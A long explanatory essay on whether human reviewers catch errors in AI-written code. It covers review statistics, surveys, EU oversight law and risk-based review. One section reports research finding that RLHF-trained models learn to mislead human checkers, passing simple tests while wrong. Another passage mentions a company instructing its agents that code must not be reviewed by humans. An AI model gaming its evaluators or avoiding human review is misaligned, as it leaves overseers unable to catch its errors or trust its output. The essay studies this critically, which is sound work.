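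The refund function would look just as plausible if a human newcomer had written it. The question for a company is therefore whether plausible errors make up a larger share of an AI system's mistakes than of the company's programmers' mistakes. Researchers could test this by collecting real errors from both sources, matching them for seriousness and hiding the author from the reviewers. The experiments with labels can't show this, because they vary what people believe about the author but keep the errors the same.

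### Models trained to win approval

Developers of language models can unintentionally make errors harder to see. Many train their models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If the raters overlook some kinds of error, the first model can earn high scores by making those errors.

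Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who check a model's answers. For the programming part, they recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program correctly solved a given problem. They could run the program and write their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The programs came from a model before and after RLHF, and the students did not know which was which.

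In a second part, on question answering, another 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), which they saw with the model's argument for that answer. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong half the time. The researchers tried two kinds of reward, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots.

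| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

The students' chance of detecting a wrong program fell from about 70% to 52%. If a programmer's chance of detecting errors fell by the same amount, she would miss 48 of every 100 defective billing changes instead of 30. The training also raised the students' overall approval rate by 14 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more often correct.

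The students put in at least as much effort after the model was trained, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 before, and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, although with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). To make the comparison fair, the figures for wrong outputs cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

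Wen and colleagues also found that before the training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a student tried, whereas afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so students relied more on running tests. They contained fewer of the obvious errors that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote.

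This supports one part of Spinellis's argument, since it shows that wrong code can lose the signs reviewers look for. But Spinellis worries about code that looks fluent, while these programs became less readable, and people missed the errors partly because they couldn't follow the code. That agrees better with what Singh and colleagues found about complexity.

The programming result is weaker evidence than it appears from the headline figures, because the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on and instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, and it matched the students' verdicts almost as closely as the students agreed with one another. Strictly, though, the experiment shows only that a model trained to pass easy tests will get wrong programs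 past people who use easy tests. Both versions of the question-answering experiment used human ratings, so they are better evidence about training a model to win human approval.

The problem also seems to come from the reward rather than the training method. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, its outputs were correct more often, and its wrong ones misled people far less. A developer that checks programs with thorough tests during training should therefore have less of this problem, at least for errors the tests can detect. Tests would reduce it for the refund function only if someone who knew the company's terms had helped write them.

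These 2024 results come from models with about seven billion parameters, which were small even then, so we can't infer from them how often today's much larger systems mislead reviewers. A more capable model may make fewer errors, but it may also be better at exploiting whatever its raters fail to check. The students also had an advantage over the billing programmer, because each of their problems came with a description of what the program had to do, while the rule about cancelled annual plans may appear nowhere in the change she has to approve.

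## What has happened to code review since AI began writing the code?

At the best-documented company, the amount of review each change gets has fallen sharply since AI began writing most of the code. Company records like these cover real reviews under real deadlines, but they can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many errors the changes contained. Experiments with known faults can measure that share, but their participants have no queue of other work and no customers to worry about.

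### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer merged, or added to the company's shared code, per month. The company put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, which supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

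At one company, the average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI tools probably don't account for the whole increase. When He et al. compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same months, they estimated that AI raised output by about half.

The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. At the pace Fagan recommended for inspection meetings on operating-system code, reading it would take 24 minutes instead of 14.

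More developers were also contributing, so the company's total volume of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

### Where the reviews went

The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning at least one human comment, fell from 39% to 21%. In both periods, about half of all pull requests received only an approval without comment.

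The percentages alone don't show how much the totals changed, so the table applies them to 1,000 pull requests in early 2025 and to the corresponding 3,100 later. The numbers are approximate because the percentages and the volume may not start from the same month.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Silent approval only | 500 | 1,460 |
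| None | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

The number of pull requests that reviewers commented on grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since the billing programmer might study it for twenty minutes, find nothing wrong and click "approve". But it is hard to believe that reviewers with twice as many changes waiting gave each one they silently approved as much attention as before.

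AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues don't measure how many errors these reviewers caught, so it is unknown whether the AI reviews made up for the lost human ones. AI reviewers may well catch slips that a tired person would miss. But an AI reviewer that has never seen the company's terms is no more likely than the AI author to know how much to refund on a cancelled annual plan.

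Human review didn't get faster either. Before the volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first work to completion. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was 73 hours in 2026. These figures include waiting time, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass this queue, and late in the period it began to let some through with an AI review and an automatic approval.

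The volume of code and the company's decision to rely on automation seem to explain the decline better than special trust in AI does. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored ones were as likely as others to get a human review.

### Why the quality figures barely moved

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and a developer's share of reverts did not rise after she started using AI. Reverts should have risen if weaker review had let through many more serious faults. The share of pull requests that the company eventually accepted fell gradually from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out slower or less visible harms.

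The merge rate is the weaker evidence of the two. Like the billing reviewer's approval rate, it can stay high either because the changes are good or because nobody is checking them.

A revert at least shows that something went wrong after the merge, but the revert rate changes little when the quality of review changes. Suppose 10% of changes are defective, a reviewer who writes comments catches 60% of the defects, and one who approves silently catches 30%. With the early 2025 mix of reviews, humans would miss 62 of the 100 defects in 1,000 changes. With the April 2026 mix, they would miss 73. If one in five escaped defects leads to a revert, the revert rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.5%, which is easy to overlook in monthly figures. But the company now makes 3,100 changes for every 1,000 it used to make, so escaped defects would rise from 62 to 227.

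This example uses invented detection rates and leaves out whatever the AI reviewers caught. A fall in the defect rate from 10% to 8.4% would also keep escaped defects at 62 per 1,000 changes. The flat revert rate is therefore compatible with somewhat worse review, better code, or both.

The example also resolves much of the apparent conflict with the experiments. If reviewers were already missing many errors before AI wrote the code, reviewing less of it would have done less harm. A stable revert rate doesn't show that reviewers caught most errors at either date.

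Reverts became more common in absolute terms, though they grew more slowly than pull requests. According to the researchers' model, a developer at the April 2026 level of AI use produced 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. The absolute number matters because a faulty change, such as one that sends a customer a wrong invoice, does the same harm however many correct changes the company also makes.

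He and colleagues also report that AI-authored pull requests are less likely to be reverts, which undo earlier changes. This finding doesn't show how often someone had to undo a change that AI wrote.

Another check found that within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, developers opened a bug fix in the same code repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. They also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they may simply have been busier. But a bug fix followed nearly half of all pull requests within a week, so a modest rise in fixes that repaired the AI's errors would be hard to detect among so many unrelated ones. The check also missed fixes by colleagues and fixes opened after the first week.

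In the same model, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, which gives some reason for concern. The researchers had no records of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were using AI to clear a backlog of old faults or were repairing new ones. AI tools also write more regular pull request titles than people do, which makes their bug fixes easier to recognise and count.

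None of these measures would detect the faulty refund function from the billing example. Unless a customer reports being refunded too much, nobody reverts the change or opens a fix, so the company loses money every month without any rise in its revert rate.

Other damage appears only when someone has to change the code again. If the AI system writes the tax rule separately in five places, every invoice can be correct until the tax changes and a programmer updates only four of the copies. He and his colleagues cite earlier research, including their own on open-source projects, that links AI coding tools to more complex code. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble with code written with AI help than with code written without it. The question remains open, and their own data can't settle it because the share of AI-authored pull requests rose most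 steeply after November 2025, leaving only about five months to observe the consequences.

The company was also an unusually favourable case, with generous budgets and many new projects. Its experience shows that a company can switch to having AI write most of its code without an immediate collapse in these figures, but it is weak evidence about companies with older code or fewer automated tests.

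### What the reviewers report

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers whether they felt they had enough time, which records of clicks and comments can't show. They conducted 24 interviews and a survey with 2,590 respondents at a large multinational software company. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the work as an intern there. The team chose most of the interviewees because they had heavy review loads, and sent the survey to a random selection of people who had recently commented on code.

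In July and August 2026, the survey asked people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding how often they ran into various problems now compared with then.

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
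| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so between 242 and 317 people answered each of these, far fewer than the headline number suggests. Even with samples that small, chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 42% to 13%.

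The low response rate is a bigger problem. Only 9% of the people emailed gave usable answers, and only 6% finished the survey. Developers who are fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond, although the most overloaded may not have had time. The answers also depend on respondents' memories of how they worked before AI. But general annoyance with AI is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because respondents said that descriptions had improved and reported no clear change in how often changes arrived without adequate tests.

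Interviewees said the pressure came from long queues, colleagues waiting for an answer, and managers who count merged pull requests. One developer said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

AI-assisted coding also makes it harder for a reviewer to rely on the author's knowledge. When a colleague wrote the refund code by hand, the reviewer could ask him why he divided by twelve. If he accepted the AI system's code without understanding it, he can't explain it, and she has to work out the company's rule herself. Several interviewees described authors who passed review comments straight to an AI system and returned with whatever it produced.

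A colleague's good record has become a less useful guide to how closely to review their code. Some interviewees used to read a reliable author's changes less closely. One now reads every change as closely as he would an intern's, because he can't tell how much of the work the author did or checked. This is sensible if he has the time, but it leaves a busy reviewer with one less way to decide what to skim.

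Review has other benefits that take longer to lose. Among respondents, 62% agreed that reviewing now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. They were divided on whether it had become less useful for keeping up with the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. One interviewee was reluctant to let an AI agent review on his behalf because reading changes was his main way of following what happened in the product. If fewer people learn how the billing code works today, fewer will be able to recognise a faulty refund in two years.

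### Does AI help reviewers keep up?

Nearly everyone in the survey by Newman and colleagues had some experience of AI in review, and 82% had used it themselves. Most thought it had helped, with 78% reporting better reviews and 68% faster ones. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who did not.

Some interviewees had turned to AI because they were already overwhelmed, which would produce the same correlation even if AI didn't slow reviewers down. AI may also shorten each review while the number of reviews grows enough to increase total review time. A programmer who cuts her reviews from ten minutes to six but receives twice as many changes spends 20% more time reviewing.

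The reports of better quality are harder to assess, because reviewers seldom find out which errors they missed. But 54% also said that AI comments missed at least one important issue in at least half of cases, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate after relying on AI.

The most common use, which 79% reported, was having the AI explain a change or guide the review. Interviewees did this more often when the change was large or the code unfamiliar, which is when they were least able to check the explanation. Suppose the newcomer to the billing team asks an AI system what the refund function does, and it replies that customers get back the unused part of the year. The reply describes the code accurately, but it makes the fault look like company policy.

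Some companies no longer have humans review code at all. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that one of them, StrongDM, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### A fix that broke something else

One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would also have disrupted the way everyone views their mail about 99% of the time. The team noticed only after the change was merged into the shared code.

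He doesn't say who approved the change, how long the reviewer had or whether the reviewer knew that part of the program. It is also unclear whether the fault reached any customers. The case shows that a serious error can get past a team's checks, but not whether the cause was haste, unfamiliarity or something else.

Newman and colleagues present it as an example of code that looks correct locally and takes domain expertise to recognize as wrong. This is plausible, because a reviewer who tested only the reported problem would have seen the change work, just as someone who tests the refund function at zero and twelve months sees two correct answers. She would have needed to know what else depended on the code to notice the damage. But a specialist with five minutes and thirty changes in her queue might also have tested only the reported problem.

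Human programmers also write fixes that break something else, so a single case can't show that AI makes them more common. To find out why this one got through, the team could have asked colleagues who hadn't heard about the fault to review the same change, including both experts and non-experts on the mail display, and given them different amounts of time. If experts caught the fault even in five minutes, lack of knowledge would be the better explanation, but if they needed half an hour, lack of time would matter too.

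### Unreviewed changes on GitHub

Few companies publish their review records, so much of the research uses GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 AI-authored pull requests in fairly popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only 16% had any human participation in the review.

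This result reflects the projects as much as the AI. For some of the projects, the data also include human-written pull requests, so the two kinds can be compared under the same review habits.

| Pull requests in the same projects | AI-authored | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Any human participation | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed by humans only, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |

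In these projects, AI-authored changes were reviewed slightly more often than human-written ones. The overall figure of 61% is high because of the remaining projects, where about 74% of AI-authored pull requests had no recorded review. Maintainers of those projects may rarely review any changes, including human-written ones.

AI-authored and human-written changes differed more in the kind of review they received than in the amount. Human-only review was much rarer for AI-authored changes. About 26% of people's comments on those changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% for human-written changes. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after looking only at the test result.

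Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so their figures don't distinguish silent approval from no review. Under that definition, most of the human reviews at the company He and colleagues studied would not be counted. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. The pull requests come from AIDev, a collection that other researchers described in 2025, so they probably reflect an early stage of AI-written code.

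More recent data suggest that open-source projects have become stricter about reviewing AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests. In mid-2025, over half of those written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by humans.

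At the company, by contrast, human review became less common. This may be because open-source maintainers often receive changes from strangers and can reject them, while the company's reviewers faced a target for merged pull requests. But the measures differ, and other GitHub research conflicts with the open-source finding. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with AI agents, which looks like automation complacency.

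The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40% of AI-authored pull requests were examined only by the developer who had asked the agent for the change. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. AI-authored changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

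A developer who reviews a refund function written by an AI is checking code he didn't write, so he may notice things he would overlook in his own. But he also wrote the request. If he asked for refunds in proportion to the unused months, he will find that the code does what he asked, and no second person will have had a chance to object to that rule.

### Stricter in principle

In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-authored pull request than a human-written one, 28% required about the same, and 11% required less. Respondents said they would use more laborious checks on AI-written code, though not more kinds of check. When the logic was complicated, 65% said they would run or inspect the tests for AI-written code, compared with 52% for human-written code. About 21% said they would rewrite part of the logic to verify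 AI-written code, compared with 11% for human-written code.

Observed behaviour supports a smaller difference in the same direction. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20% longer from first human review to decision. The number of revision rounds was the same, although *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a larger analysis by Zhong and colleagues in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more.

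Extra comments and delays don't prove that reviewers looked harder. AI-authored changes may be more difficult in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and reviewers may put off changes they dread. But the figures don't support the idea that reviewers approve AI-written code more readily than a colleague's.

The survey and the company's records seem to conflict because respondents compared their current reviews of AI-written and human-written code, while the records show a fall in substantive reviews over time. Suppose the billing programmer used to spend ten minutes on every change. Now that her queue has doubled, she spends five minutes on a colleague's change and six on the AI system's. She can truthfully say that she is stricter with AI. But in the search model with a mean search time of five minutes, she misses 30% of the errors in the AI's changes, compared with 14% when she spent ten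 minutes on each change.

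## What do laws and organisations require of a human reviewer?

Laws written for AI seldom require a company to have a human review AI-written code. Lawmakers have been more concerned with machines that help decide who gets a loan, a job or an insurance payment. In the EU, the AI Act sets duties for organisations that develop or use certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against decisions made by a machine alone. Both laws rely on a person who can overrule the machine, but neither sets the share of its errors that the person must catch.

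### Human oversight in the AI Act

Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, and override it or shut it down safely.

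Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check each output before it takes effect. An employer could instead ask someone to watch the overall results and step in when they look wrong, if that suits the risk and the system's autonomy.

The overseer must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy. In the trial Sánchez describes, flawed suggestions harmed the reasoning even of physicians who had taken a course on AI.

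*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise because people who trust a machine are less likely to notice its failures. It says Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. The claim that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge them is too strong, since it names automation bias, but the rest of the criticism is fairer, because Article 14 doesn't explain how to keep a person alert when the system is nearly always right.

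The deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a high-risk system, must choose the overseer. *Article 26* requires the overseer to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't specify years of experience or minutes per case. An overseer with far too little time arguably lacks the necessary support, but the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. American law, by contrast, caps the number of cervical smear slides a person may examine in a day. The European Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which may include more detail on review time.

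### Two people for one match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as identifying people in a crowd by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a football stadium is allowed to use such a system to find banned fans. A second steward will catch some of the false matches that the first misses, though probably fewer than if the two stewards' misses were independent. She may also reject a true match that the first steward confirmed, which is a reasonable trade-off if the aim is to protect innocent visitors.

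The word "separately" doesn't make clear whether the second person may know the first person's verdict. If so, the stewards could fail to check independently, as nurses in Sydney usually did when double-checking, even though hospital policy required independence.

The rule also has a large exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match there could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the people whom an error could harm most may not get the second check.

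### When the duties start, and for whom

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

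A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For other systems, whether the rules apply may depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* does not list ordinary software development. A company that uses an AI system only to write billing code therefore has no evident duty under Article 26 to give its reviewer enough time or to choose someone who knows about refunds. It must still support its staff's AI literacy, as must users of any AI system. The 2026 amendments softened that duty, and the law now states that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

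AI used to manage programmers can be high-risk, because Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI that evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour. The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include one that assigns work to a law firm's associates by scoring their billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails. A system that assigned code reviews to whichever programmers had approved changes fastest would be similar. The company would then have legal duties over how it chose the reviewer, but not over how well she reviewed the code.

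Annex III also covers AI that serves as a safety component in services such as gas or electricity supply. Under the amended definition, a component counts if it is meant to prevent risks to health and safety or if its failure would endanger people's health or safety. An AI system that decides when to shut down a gas pipeline would probably qualify, but a coding assistant that helped write a conventional shutdown program probably would not, because it plays no part in operating the pipeline.

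General-purpose systems are harder to classify, since the same product can write billing code and rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification depends on how the provider describes the product. It counts as high-risk if the provider's materials present it as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The draft does not make clear what this would mean for a company that used such a product only to write billing code. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

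### When does a human decision count?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. A bank not covered by an exception might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click "reject" on every loan application that its software has marked for rejection.

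Under EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), an employee who routinely applies the machine's result without actually influencing it doesn't make the decision human. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly asks whether a person reviews the decision before it takes effect and is free to alter it.

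"Competence" can mean having a role that allows the reviewer to change a result, or being able to tell when the result is wrong. The Spanish authority's test uses the first meaning, as Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* summarises it. A reviewer can meet that test and still miss an error. The newcomer to the billing team, for example, has full authority to reject the faulty refund function but doesn't know that he should.

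These tests don't set a minimum review time, but a reviewer who must consider the relevant data needs enough time to read it. An employee who has one minute for a loan file that takes four minutes to read can't consider everything in it.

The Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. It ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend, so the bank's involvement doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22. Legiscope, a compliance company, cautions in its guide *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making* that the ruling doesn't cover every score or every decision that a person makes with a machine's help.

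Legiscope suggests asking whether the reviewer makes her own assessment, whether she can overturn the result, and whether she does so in cases that matter. It adds that the number of overturned decisions is not a mechanical test. This is sensible because even a perfect reviewer would overturn few decisions if the system rarely made mistakes.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced its Article 22, on automated decisions, in February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A reviewer must still be meaningfully involved to change a decision's legal status. For law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

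Employers don't always meet this standard. The ICO examined how more than 30 of them used automated tools in recruitment, and A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The EU's draft examples describe a similar case in which software labels job applicants "high risk" and recruiters may move them down the list before anyone opens their files. The Commission treats the software as high-risk even though the process formally includes human review.

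### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known case of nominal review involves the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software set aside claims for tests and treatments that Cigna didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis. A doctor then signed the rejections in batches. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they did this without opening the patients' files.

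At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours; at one minute each, they would take 5,000 hours. A doctor who signs fifty claims at once may not look at any of them, so the average doesn't mean that every claim got a one-second glance.

Cigna replied that the software speeds up payment for routine claims, that it matches codes and involves no AI, and that the reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. The timing matters for patients' health, but patients whose claims are rejected can still face a bill. None of this shows that a doctor considered each case.

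Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The suit may not show how many of the rejections were wrong. If the matching rules were good, few may have been, and the doctors' signatures would have made little difference to the outcomes.

EU law doesn't govern these claims, but its tests help identify what Cigna's reviews lacked. Cigna's doctors had medical training and the authority to approve a claim but, according to the reporters, didn't look at the relevant data. A company could therefore satisfy a rule about reviewers' training and authority even if its reviewers never examined the data.

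### Can a duty to review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, such as judging how accurate an algorithm's advice is and overruling it when they should. The policies can still make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. A city that would hesitate to let software alone decide who gets a benefit may adopt it once an official has to sign each decision, even if the official catches almost none of its errors.

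Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the use was appropriate and provide evidence that people could oversee the algorithm as planned. The agency would therefore have to test the reviewers as well as the algorithm.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a system's human operator takes the blame after an error, which protects the technology's reputation. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots suddenly in control. Accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice for this situation.

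The billing programmer is in a similar position if she approves the faulty refund function. Her name is on the approval, but the manager who gave her five minutes and the supplier of the AI system are not in the record.

A good reply to Green is that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. Corrêa, in *Better together*, finds three claims in the literature that link human oversight to fairness. One is that oversight creates accountability by giving the task to an identifiable person. If an insurer rejects a claim, the patient can ask that person for reasons and supply facts that were missing from the file. Article 22 supports this in some cases by giving people the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

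Reviewing only contested decisions can also be more productive than reviewing all of them. Suppose an insurer rejects 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If patients contest 30 of the wrong rejections and 18 of the correct ones, more than 60% of the contested rejections are wrong, compared with 10% of the original batch. The reviewer has only 48 cases, so she can spend half an hour on each. But even if she corrects every error she reviews, the 70 patients who didn't contest their wrong rejections still don't get the payment they were due.

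The reply is therefore a good reason to keep a named reviewer, but not to rely on her to protect against errors. It also helps little when nobody complains, as when a refund is too large. And it answers Elish only if the reviewer had the time, knowledge and authority to decide differently. If she didn't, whoever set those conditions should also have to answer for the error.

### Who has to review AI-written code?

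Software organisations are largely free to write their own rules on human review, and these vary widely. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from Debian, the volunteer project behind a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, require human review of all pull requests. The reasons include security and the need for a human to take responsibility. StrongDM, by contrast, forbids its AI agents from having code reviewed by humans. Newman and colleagues list it and OpenAI among the companies that have built systems to develop software with little or no human involvement.

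The need for someone to be responsible is a reason to keep human review even if reviewers miss many errors. The security argument, by contrast, depends on reviewers finding flaws that automated checks miss.

A rule that a person must approve everything and a rule that forbids review both treat a corrected spelling mistake and a new tax calculation alike. The first takes up time the reviewer could have spent on the tax calculation. The second saves that time, but Deming's reasoning about inspection supports it only where a company knows that the expected cost of errors is lower than the cost of checking.

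A requirement for human review also doesn't settle what the reviewer looks at. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of the developers who answered the question said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Asked separately, 56% of the same group said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. Such a reviewer might find the fault in the refund function by asking which refund rule the company had promised its customers, but might miss a rounding error that a line-by-line reader would have caught.

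## Which changes make review more reliable?

A company that writes its own review rules can adjust how much time reviewers have, which changes they see and what they know before they start. It can also automate some of the checking. No remedy works on every cause of missed errors, since extra time, for instance, can't replace missing knowledge.

### Spending time where the defects are

Suppose the billing company has ten hours to review 120 changes, or five minutes per change. Half the changes are low-risk, such as new wording on an invoice, and 2% of those are defective. The other half are high-risk, such as new tax rules, and 10% of those are defective. On average, the batch contains 7.2 defects, six of them in the high-risk half.

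In the search-time model with a mean search time of five minutes, a reviewer who spends five minutes on every change misses 37% of the defects, so 2.6 escape. If she skips the low-risk half, she can spend ten minutes on each high-risk change and miss only 14% of the defects there. Even if nothing else checks the low-risk changes and all their defects escape, the total falls to 2.0.

This depends on someone sorting the changes correctly. If the labels are uninformative, 6% of the changes in each half are defective, and skipping review of one half lets 4.1 defects through.

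| Minutes per change (low-risk / high-risk) | Defects that escape if the labels are right | Defects that escape if the labels are uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 / 7 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 0 / 10 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

A company that isn't sure its risk labels are accurate should probably choose the option in the middle row, which gets most of the benefit with a small part of the risk. Skipping the low-risk half works better than giving both halves equal time only if the low-risk half contains less than about 27% of the defects. With accurate labels, it contains 17%.

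A company that skips the low-risk changes can check the labels by fully reviewing a random tenth of them. In this example, the reviewer spends ten minutes on each of six low-risk changes and nine minutes on each high-risk change, and about 2.1 defects escape instead of 2.0. After ten such batches, the reviewer should have found one defect in the sample if the labels are right and three if they are worthless. This is weak evidence, but it accumulates with each batch, and collecting it lets few extra defects escape.

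The calculation also treats all defects as equally harmful, so any change that could do serious damage, such as charging every customer twice, belongs in the high-risk half.

### Limits on load and size

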